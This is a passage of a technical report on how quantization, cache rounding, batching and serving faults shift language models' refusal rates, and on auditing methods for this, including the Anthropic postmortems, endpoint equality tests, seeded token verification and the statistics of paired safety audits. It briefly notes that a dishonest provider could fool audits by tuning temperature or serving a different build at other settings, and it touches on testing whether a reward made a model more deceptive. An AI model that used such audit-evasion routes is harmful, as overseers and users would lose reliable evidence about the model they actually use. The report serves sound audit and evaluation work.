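### Decision margins

How close a model is to changing its mind offers a partial explanation of which prompts flip. The margin $m$ is the gap in log-probability between the model's preferred option and the next best one. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes it, a study of 16 language models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed that quantization changes the margin to roughly

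$$m' \approx c\,m + b$$

with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinking a positive margin cannot change a decision by itself, because the margin stays positive. A flip needs a negative offset $b$ or some random variation around the line. If $c$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.2, a margin of 0.2 becomes −0.04 and the decision flips, while a margin of 2 becomes 1.4 and the decision stands.

*Sirius-Tiamat* found a different pattern in a small model that chooses between fixed options. Its margins did not shrink in proportion. At 4 bits they fell by about 0.4 on average, with random variation of 1.3. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantization purely as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

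$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half a standard deviation would flip 31 percent of the time, and one with a margin of two standard deviations only 2 percent. In 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 89 to 100 percent of flips had margins below two standard deviations. The formula did worse for language models acting as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6 percent of decisions would flip, and 37.6 percent did.

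Neither check measured refusals, but the idea could explain how unbiased noise shifts a refusal rate. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 100 harmful prompts and narrowly complies with 40, and noise flips 30 percent of each. It loses 30 refusals and gains 12, so it refuses 18 fewer prompts. A model with more narrow compliances than narrow refusals would refuse more prompts instead. This might be why a weakly safeguarded model such as SmolLM3-3B suffers more. It does not explain Kaya's two shifts. If it did, the random errors should have pushed each model in the same direction as the real errors, but on average they barely did.

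### Rounding the cache instead of the weights

Developers can also quantize the KV cache without quantizing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that a 4-bit cache eliminated most of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and some of Mistral-7B's, while Llama-3.1-8B remained safe. Repeating the test with random sampling changed the share of flipped refusals by less than 5 percentage points, so the collapse was not specific to greedy decoding.

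In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, a much wider range than Kaya or Kadadekar tested. Low-bit caches caused sudden losses of refusal that ordinary text-quality checks did not reveal. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to whether the parts of the activations that carry refusal coincide with unusually large values. Such values can force a quantizer to use coarser steps for the numbers around them, as with the large weight in the group of five.

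## When the served model differs from the tested one

An evaluator usually tests a model on one serving stack, while users may reach a model of the same name through several others. Many companies host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and each chooses its own hardware, number format and sampling settings. Users see only the name, so they cannot tell whether a provider has quantized the weights or the cache. Developers that serve their own models on several kinds of chip can also fail to notice when a model starts giving worse answers on one kind.

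### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and September 2025, three unrelated faults degraded some responses. The company described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

| Fault | Models | Period in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | from August 5, fixed September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% at worst |
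| Misconfigured TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | not published |
| Faulty token selection on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | from late August, rolled back September 4 to 12 | not published |

The 16 percent figure comes from the routing fault, which was unrelated to rounding. Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for longer texts, and a load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the misrouted share peaked at that level in a single hour on August 31. The share also varied by platform, and never exceeded 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service.

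The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault involved number formats. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 99 percent. The model computed these probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processors work in FP32, and the compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Suppose the highest logit is 20.1, which BF16 rounds to 20.125. If one step finds the maximum in BF16 and another keeps only tokens whose FP32 logit reaches that maximum, the most probable token is dropped because 20.1 is less than 20.125.

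In December 2024, Anthropic saw tokens disappear at temperature zero and added a workaround. Its engineers rewrote the sampling code in August 2025 and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been masking a worse fault in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens and should make mistakes only among the least probable of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The fault was a compiler bug rather than a rounding error, but it was just as hard to reproduce, since it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on.

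Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), places the effect on Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5. The engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution.

### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the degradation users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a wrong token partway through an answer may not make the final result wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

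A fault that affects few requests is hard to see in an average score. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, about eight prompts in a 1,000-prompt evaluation will go there. Even if all eight fail, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.95 points for a model that scores 90 percent. Anthropic has since written more sensitive evaluations and runs them continuously on its production systems.

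The postmortem contains no refusal rates from the faulty servers, so it is unknown whether refusals stayed the same or changed without the safety evaluations detecting it.

A second incident, in spring 2026, came from the software around the model rather than from arithmetic. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. The API and the inference servers were unaffected, so evaluating the same models through the API would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first either. When Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3 percent drop from the instruction to write less.

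### Comparing samples from two endpoints

Outsiders cannot inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare its responses with those of the published weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The auditor samples several completions of each prompt from the provider and several from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether completions from different sources are less alike than completions from the same source.

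Their measure of likeness, $k$, is the number of positions at which two completions have the same token or character. With $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the provider, the distance between them is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

Suppose two completions from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the provider at 14, and one from each source at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4, apart from a scaling factor. If both sources had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor also computes the distance between many pairs of samples from the trusted copy and flags the provider only if the provider's distance is unusually large compared with those.

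In simulations with 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test detected models that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4 percent of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The test was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32, which is useful because few auditors would object to that difference.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, for four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its responses differed from those of both the FP32 and the FP16 versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

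A failed test does not identify the cause. Perplexity's completions were unusually similar to one another, which could come from a sampling setting as easily as from altered weights. A pass does not prove that the provider serves the original weights either. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

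The distance also predicts quality only weakly. For Llama-3 8B, Perplexity's endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. But across pairs of endpoints and model versions, the distance explained only 39 percent of the variation in how much their scores differed on a set of programming problems. Gao and colleagues did not measure refusals.

### Moonshot's checks on its vendors

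The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them, so it can use its own service as the reference. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, the structured requests with which an agent runs a search or a program. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor, then compares when the model calls a tool and what each call contains against the official results.

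*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a result in which some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the reference. These figures may overstate the problem, because the reference does not match itself perfectly. In a November 2025 test of the later Kimi K2 Thinking at temperature 1, Moonshot listed its own Turbo endpoint at "73 percent or more". The official endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and the vendor Fireworks made 1,703, or 13 percent fewer, though every call from both had the correct format.

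A vendor can score low because its chat template, the set of rules that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, is out of date. The model then receives a different prompt, which higher numerical precision would not fix. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running the verifier on vLLM, recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with updated templates.

In 2026 Moonshot broadened the checks in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They now test image input and programming as well as tool calls, and use the AIME 2025 maths competition to expose cache bugs and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers. But rounding alone can change a model's score under greedy decoding by several problems on a test with so few, so one low score is not good evidence against a vendor. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can test their servers before release,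 and plans a public leaderboard.

### Re-running a response with the same seed

A stricter check tests whether the provider's tokens are the ones the advertised model would have produced. Providers use different GPUs and kernels, so even honest responses differ. If every server used identical hardware and identical batch-invariant software, a verifier could repeat the request and look for an exact match. The DiFR method of Karvonen and colleagues instead measures the size of each disagreement and compares it with the disagreements between honest servers.

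The method relies on a sampling procedure that many engines use. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the engine takes the logit $\ell_i$, adds a random number $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the largest total. This chooses each token with exactly its softmax probability if the random numbers come from a suitable distribution. A verifier with the same seed adds the same random numbers.

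The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole response through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the text again. At each position it finds its own preferred token $v$ and compares it with the provider's token $c$:

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

If the provider's token matches the verifier's, the score is zero. Suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 20.20 and 20.16, and the provider chose the second token. The score is 0.04, a gap that rounding could easily reverse. If the provider chose a token with a total of 17.20, the score is 3, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one changed token does not invalidate the comparison at later positions.

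More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs, and most still matched in faulty ones, so a single token is weak evidence of whether a run is faulty. The verifier therefore caps extreme scores, averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted servers.

### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two dense models with 8 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran unaltered versions on two types of GPU, with and without splitting the model across four GPUs, and compared them with deliberately altered versions.

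The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest case, calculated only over thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of honest batches. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Tokens compared | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 | 0.998 |
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
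| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 1.000 |

The paper's summary gives an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but that figure doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. With the 1 percent limit, the method needs closer to 1,000 tokens. A few long answers contain enough tokens in either case. The small temperature change went undetected because its effect was no larger than the differences between honest servers. But a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same GPU model, number of GPUs and engine as the provider.

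A simpler check measures how probable the provider's text is under the trusted model, without using the seed. To detect quantization, it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as the seeded comparison. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until the average probability looks right, which did not work against the seeded comparison.

A second version of the method compares activations instead of tokens. The provider multiplies the activations for each token by a random matrix, which reduces them to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving distances, and sends the list with the text. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the lists. With the 1 percent limit, four tokens were enough to identify 4-bit weights perfectly in Qwen3-30B-A3B. However, the provider has to modify its servers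 to use this version. Matching activations also don't show that the right model chose the tokens, only that it processed the text.

That distinction matters for faults like Anthropic's, which arose in token selection after the model had computed its logits. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault of this kind by making the sampler choose at random between the two most probable tokens 1 percent of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores did not detect the fault, but counting only the most extreme scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

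### Which differences count as honest

The method requires deciding which servers to trust, which was difficult for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Karvonen and colleagues had planned to count a run with Hugging Face's general-purpose library as honest because it used the same BF16 weights. Its average score, leaving out tokens excluded by the verifier's sampling limits, was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model and 0.02 for the FP8 cache. They dropped the run from the main comparison because they considered a difference that large too big to be harmless noise. For the two dense models, runs with the same library were indistinguishable from the other honest runs.

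The choice is defensible, but it means the detection figures for this model apply to providers that use vLLM. A provider that uses another engine could fail the test even if it hasn't changed the weights. Expert routing is a likely reason for the large gap.

### Five providers in November 2025

At temperature zero the formula doesn't use random numbers, so an outsider can run the check without the provider's seed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between the scores of the researchers' own BF16 version and their version with an FP8 cache. SiliconFlow advertised an FP8 model, and its score was close to that of one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the BF16 reference.

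At least two of those three providers, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed partly because they used an older chat template with an older system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Their scores show that they ran different configurations, not that their answers were worse. The results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who had flagged Groq's endpoint for the same model in 2024 and passed DeepInfra's. The providers may have changed their servers in between, or the two tests may be sensitive to different things.

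Confirming that a provider serves a 4-bit build would not establish whether the served model is less safe, because some 4-bit builds refuse less than the original and others refuse as much or more. A provider could also serve the full model at temperature zero, where audits are easy, and a cheaper one at other temperatures. Auditors can rule that out only if providers accept seeds from users and disclose how they sample.

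Outsiders can't run this comparison on closed models such as Claude because they don't have the weights. The developer can run it on its own traffic, and outsiders can still use the two-sample test to check whether an endpoint's responses have changed since an earlier date.

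## How an audit can separate numerical effects from real ones

A change in a model's refusals can be real even if its cause is numerical. If rounding alone makes a 4-bit build refuse fewer harmful requests than the original every time an auditor repeats the test, its users get a less safe model. But if two runs of the same build refuse the same number of harmful requests and differ only in which ones, the model is as safe as before. An audit has to check whether a difference recurs on the stack that people use, and then find its cause.

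### Recording the stack and testing the one users get

An auditor needs a record detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and sampling settings. To help identify numerical effects, the record should also include the GPU model and count, the engine version, the batch size or load, and the number formats of the weights, activations and cache.

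Storing the exact input tokens and the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position also helps. Where two responses diverge, the probabilities show how close the top candidates were. In a dense BF16 model, a gap of one or two rounding steps between them could come from rounding. If one token was far more probable in the first run but the second run produced another, the auditor should look for a different prompt, a sampling setting or a bug. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to judge this way, because a different choice of experts can change the probabilities substantially.

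The test should run on the stack that will serve users, with the same build and chat template and under typical load. Kadadekar calls this exact-stack validation. Before a full run, the Network suggests trying a small set of questions and investigating any large departure from the developer's published scores. This catches only serious faults, because on 50 questions with a true score of 80 percent, the standard error is 5.7 points, and a 5-point loss would look like chance.

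### Pairs, controls and a null

An auditor should give both conditions the same prompts and compare the responses in pairs, which cancels out differences in prompt difficulty. If the refusal rate is near 90 percent and each condition gets a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Using the same 1,000 prompts for both conditions reduces the standard error to 0.7 points if the refusal label changes on 5 percent of them.

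An audit can use capability questions to check whether a change is specific to safety. If a build refuses less and also solves far fewer maths problems, it may simply be damaged, and some of its apparent compliance may be incoherent text. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are a second control, because a model can look safer just by refusing more of everything.

A null condition measures how many labels change when nothing important has changed. For a move to new GPUs, the null is a repeat run on the old GPUs under ordinary load. For a 4-bit build, the null can be an 8-bit build, as in Kaya's experiments. A repeat run in deterministic mode is not useful as a null because it produces no changes by design, which hides the variation that users experience.

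The auditor should choose the main comparison, the threshold and the rules for excluding data before seeing any results. Someone who compares 20 harmless builds with the original at the usual 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm. Kaya therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

### Reading the responses

Automatic labels need checking by hand, since most of the flips that Kadadekar's scorer flagged were refusals worded differently. The reviewer should not know which condition produced each response. They should read every pair whose label changed and a random sample of the rest, because a scorer can also miss real flips.

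Kaya's hand labels agreed with the judge on 78 to 90 percent of replies, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found harmful content in 21 percent of the forced-start replies and Kaya in 38 percent. Much of the disagreement came from the 128-token limit. The two disagreed on 28 percent of the replies that the limit cut off, but on only 13 percent of those that ended naturally. Letting replies finish is therefore an easy way to improve the labels, and it can matter more than the choice of GPU.

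### A worked example

An auditor sends 1,000 harmful prompts to an old and a new serving stack and gets these labels:

| | New stack refuses | New stack complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old stack refuses | 870 | 30 |
| Old stack complies | 20 | 80 |

Fifty labels changed, so churn is 5 percent. Compliance rose from 100 prompts to 110, a shift of 1 point. With $b = 30$ flips to compliance, $c = 20$ flips to refusal and $n = 1{,}000$ prompts, the standard error of the shift is

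$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{50 - 0.1}}{1000} \approx 0.0071$$

or about 0.7 points. The 95 percent interval is the shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points.

McNemar's test uses only the 50 changed labels, because the 950 unchanged ones cannot favour either stack. If the new stack were neither more nor less compliant, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often 50 fair tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20:

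$$p = 2\,P(X \ge 30), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(50,\, 0.5)$$

This gives a $p$-value of 0.20, which is not good evidence of a change, because a split this uneven would arise by chance in about one audit in five.

Hand review can strengthen or weaken such a result. If only 12 of the flips to compliance and 4 of the flips to refusal are genuine, the shift falls to 0.8 points, but the $p$-value also falls, to 0.08, because the false flips had made the two directions look more balanced. If the reviewer also reads 95 of the 950 unchanged pairs and finds one real flip that the scorer missed, that suggests about ten in the full set, enough to make either conclusion unsafe until the reviewer reads more pairs.

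The number of prompts an audit needs depends on the churn as well as on the shift it is looking for. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true shift at the 5 percent level,

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{churn}}{\text{shift}^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.05}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

| Churn | To detect a 1-point shift | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 prompts | 390 | not possible |
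| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 160 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 630 |

One entry is missing because a shift cannot be larger than the churn. At the 18 percent churn that Kaya found for two 4-bit builds, a few hundred prompts can reveal only large shifts. An auditor can also sample several responses to each prompt, which averages out some of the random flips. McNemar's test then no longer applies to the individual responses, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. A simple alternative is a bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the shift each time, and gets the interval from the spread of the results.

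### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

The worked example did not show a difference, but its interval includes an increase of 2 points, so it did not rule one out. A small enough audit will almost never find a significant difference, however unsafe the new stack is.

Showing that two stacks are equivalent requires a separate test from showing that they differ. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable shift in either direction, and then usually runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the auditor can claim equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

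If the same proportions appeared in 3,900 prompts, the 90 percent interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The new stack's slightly higher compliance would then be statistically significant, but the stacks would still be equivalent within the 2 points the auditor had decided to tolerate.

Kaya's results show how much the labels can affect a test of equivalence. In the forced start, the judge's labels for 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B gave an estimated shift of zero, with a 90 percent interval from −3.0 to 3.0 points, within the 5-point margin for equivalence. The hand labels gave a shift of only 0.7 points, but they covered so few replies that the interval ran from −9.1 to 10.7 points, too wide to establish equivalence.

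An auditor should set the margin, the largest change that counts as negligible, from the consequences of an error rather than from the data. If compliance rises by 2 percentage points, a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day would answer 2,000 more of them. That might be acceptable for mild insults but not for instructions on making weapons. For the most dangerous requests, an auditor may care only about increases and test whether compliance has risen by less than the margin.

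Near-equal averages can also hide large changes in individual models. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) reports a preregistered comparison of six frontier models, each tested directly and inside several scaffolds (software that turns a model into an agent). Averaged over the models, every scaffold raised the share of answers that did not flatter the user by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But under one scaffold, that share fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. An audit of several builds should therefore report a separate result for each.

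### Tracing a shift to its cause

If a shift remains after these checks, the auditor can look for its cause by changing one component at a time. If the input tokens are identical, the chat template is not the cause. Rerunning the prompts with batch-invariant kernels tests for an effect of batching, and rerunning them with FP32 arithmetic tests for rounding during the calculation. Neither rerun removes the effect of quantized weights, so the auditor has to test for that by running the original weights on the same stack.

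An audit that reruns only the flipped prompts needs a control, because prompts selected for having flipped once often won't flip again, whatever the conditions. When Kadadekar reran 55 such cases, 33 no longer flipped even with standard kernels. Without that control, the batch-invariant kernels would have seemed to prevent all 55 flips.

### Deterministic runs or repeated ones

Deterministic inference lets another person replay a run and check it token by token. But the run is only one sample of the many responses the model could have given, and replaying it gives no information about the others. Repeated runs under ordinary conditions show how widely results vary, though nobody can reproduce any one of them exactly.

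Determinism is clearly better for debugging. An engineer who wants to know why a model complied with one request needs to be able to reproduce that response to test how changing the prompt, the kernel or the weights affects it. vLLM's documentation lists engine and model-code debugging among the main uses of its batch-invariant mode.

Testing a model against a release threshold requires repeated runs, because the threshold is a rate. If a model must refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests and refuses 91 percent of 1,000, the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval is 89.5 percent, so the test has not shown that the model meets the threshold. A deterministic rerun would produce the same 91 percent and would not narrow the interval.

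Whether more runs or more prompts would help depends on what the threshold refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a February 2026 report by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (the score on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (the score on all questions of the same kind). Repeated runs mainly make the estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, so a claim about harmful requests in general also requires testing more requests.

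Running each question several times also reveals differences that don't show up in an average score. NIST researchers compared two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On questions about small tables, the models tended to give the same result every time, and some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, results varied more from one attempt to the next. In a refusal test, consistent failures on certain requests would point to specific problems that developers could fix, while results that varied between attempts would suggest a more general unreliability.

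Rare severe behaviours need the most samples. If a model never misbehaves in $n$ independent responses, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a thousand responses therefore takes about 3,000 independent responses without a failure. Running one prompt 3,000 times with deterministic greedy decoding counts as only one response, because every run gives the same output.

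An auditor can get responses that are both varied and reproducible by sampling at a normal temperature with many different seeds on a deterministic stack. Anyone who finds a dangerous response can then replay it from its seed. Inference is slower on this stack, and the auditor should still test a sample on the ordinary production stack, whose arithmetic may differ.

### Before crediting a reward or a dataset

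Researchers may want to show that a new reward or dataset made a model more deceptive. Comparing one RL run that uses it with one that doesn't is not enough, because two runs with the same reward and dataset can also differ. Testing both models on 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 measures them more precisely, but there is still only one training run for each setup.

With $k$ runs per reward and a standard deviation $s$ between runs, the standard error of the difference in mean refusal rate between two rewards is $s\sqrt{2/k}$. Nobody appears to have published $s$ for refusal after RL. If it were 2.5 points, the upper end of the range in one supervised fine-tuning study, the difference would have to reach 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level with three runs per reward, 3.6 with five and 2.3 with ten. Three runs per reward are too few for a permutation test, which measures how often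 randomly dividing the same six results into two groups of three gives a difference at least as large. The results can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is 0.10.

The runs should differ only in the reward or dataset, and the records should make that possible to check:

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Seeds for weights, data order and sampling | Separates planned randomness from rounding |
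| Versions of the sampler, trainer, kernels and drivers | An upgrade between runs can change the arithmetic |
| Number formats in the sampler, the trainer and the final evaluation | A mismatch can bias training or change the finished model |
| GPU models and how each program splits the model | Both affect the order of addition |
| Frequency of weight updates to the sampler | Separates policy lag from numerical discrepancy |
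| Mismatch statistics throughout training | Shows whether one reward produced a less stable run |
| Correction method and share of data it discarded | Different rewards can lead to different discarded data |
| Every run, including those that collapsed | Leaving out failures biases the comparison |

SWIFT's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning framework, describes a setting that records statistics on the mismatch between training and inference, including the KL divergence, the effective sample size, the variance of the importance weights and the share of those weights that are clipped. The setting doesn't change the loss, so researchers can use it even in runs that don't correct for the mismatch.

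Papers should give the formula for each statistic they report, because the choice of formula can make the same disagreement in log-probabilities look catastrophic or negligible. SWIFT calculates a response's importance weight as the geometric mean of its token weights, while other methods multiply the token weights together. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.01 in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 22,000 and the geometric mean is 1.01.

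To test whether a new reward made a model more or less deceptive, researchers can run a numerical control that keeps the old reward and changes only the inference engine or number format. If deception changes as much in the control as it did under the new reward, they cannot yet attribute the change to the reward. They should also test the finished weights in both the sampler and the trainer, because a behaviour that appears in only one may depend on its arithmetic.

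### Numerical effects beside other sources of variation

How an evaluator asks and scores questions often changes safety results more than batching does. In the pilot exercise behind the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same school maths test. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that each institute got a different score, and they traced the differences to how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed.

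The table ranks the effects roughly by size. They come from different models and tests, so the order is only a guide.

| What changed | Reported effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | From no clear shift to over 50 points less refusal | Kaya; Kadadekar |
| A bug in the answer extractor | 48 points on one benchmark | *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* |
| Instructions to check for bias | 2 to 22 points worse on a bias test | *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* |
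| Open-ended instead of multiple-choice questions | 6 to 20 points safer on three tests | *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* |
| Scaffold | 17 points worse to 19 better for single models | *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* |
| Hand labels instead of a judge | 17 points more harmful content | Kaya |
| Seed in fine-tuning | Up to 9 points | Fraser and colleagues |
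| Inference engine | 9 points on a jailbreak test | Pape and colleagues |
| Batching with greedy decoding | 0.3 points, or up to 2 on 100 prompts | Kadadekar; Zhang, Xu and colleagues |

Quantization belongs near the top because a few builds changed drastically, although many barely changed. The scaffold's effect comes partly from question format. One scaffold split each task among several model calls and usually dropped the answer choices. Keeping them recovered 40 to 89 percent of the lost safety score.

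According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that the choice of API provider caused the widest swings in benchmark results, ahead of prompt wording and temperature. Switching providers may change the build, the template and the token limit at once, so the result does not show how much of the variation came from arithmetic.

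An auditor with a limited budget should check the answer extractor, the prompt and the judge first, then compare the served build with the original, and look into kernels and batch sizes last. This order may not hold for deception or sabotage in long agent tasks, because the studies behind it measured refusal, bias, truthfulness and flattery, mostly in short answers.

### What official guidance asks for

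A July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of batching, and that providers may serve the same model with different quantization. It advises running several trials per question, using a power analysis to choose the number of questions, and reporting uncertainty intervals around the results. The guide is mainly about capability and leaves out refusal testing, tests of how a model tends to behave, and agent evaluations, which are the areas with the least evidence on numerical effects. Most of the advice would apply to them unchanged.

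NIST's guidance is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft discusses the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs argued that repetition should be a basic requirement. They run each task five times and want evaluators to report the worst outcomes as well as the average. Five runs are a reasonable minimum for measuring consistency, but they would reveal a 1-in-100 failure only about 5 percent of the time.

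In Europe, the main document is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which applies to developers that sign it. The Network notes that Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) included the same three standards in a sample safety framework. Appendix 3 also requires developers to draw out a model's abilities in ways that match its "expected use context".

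Under these terms, an auditor can reasonably ask for tests of the served build, because a score from a BF16 model may not hold for a 4-bit copy. But "reproducibility" could mean anything from identical tokens to the same release decision, so an evaluation report should state which standard it used.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, do not fully describe how the tests were run. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reviewed major model cards in early 2026 and found none that specified whether safety questions were multiple-choice or open-ended. Some disclosures do include repeated attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers with the Code's requirements, mentions pass@5 results in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5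 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. It is a sensible measure of a model's best performance, but it does not show how much the result would vary in another five attempts.

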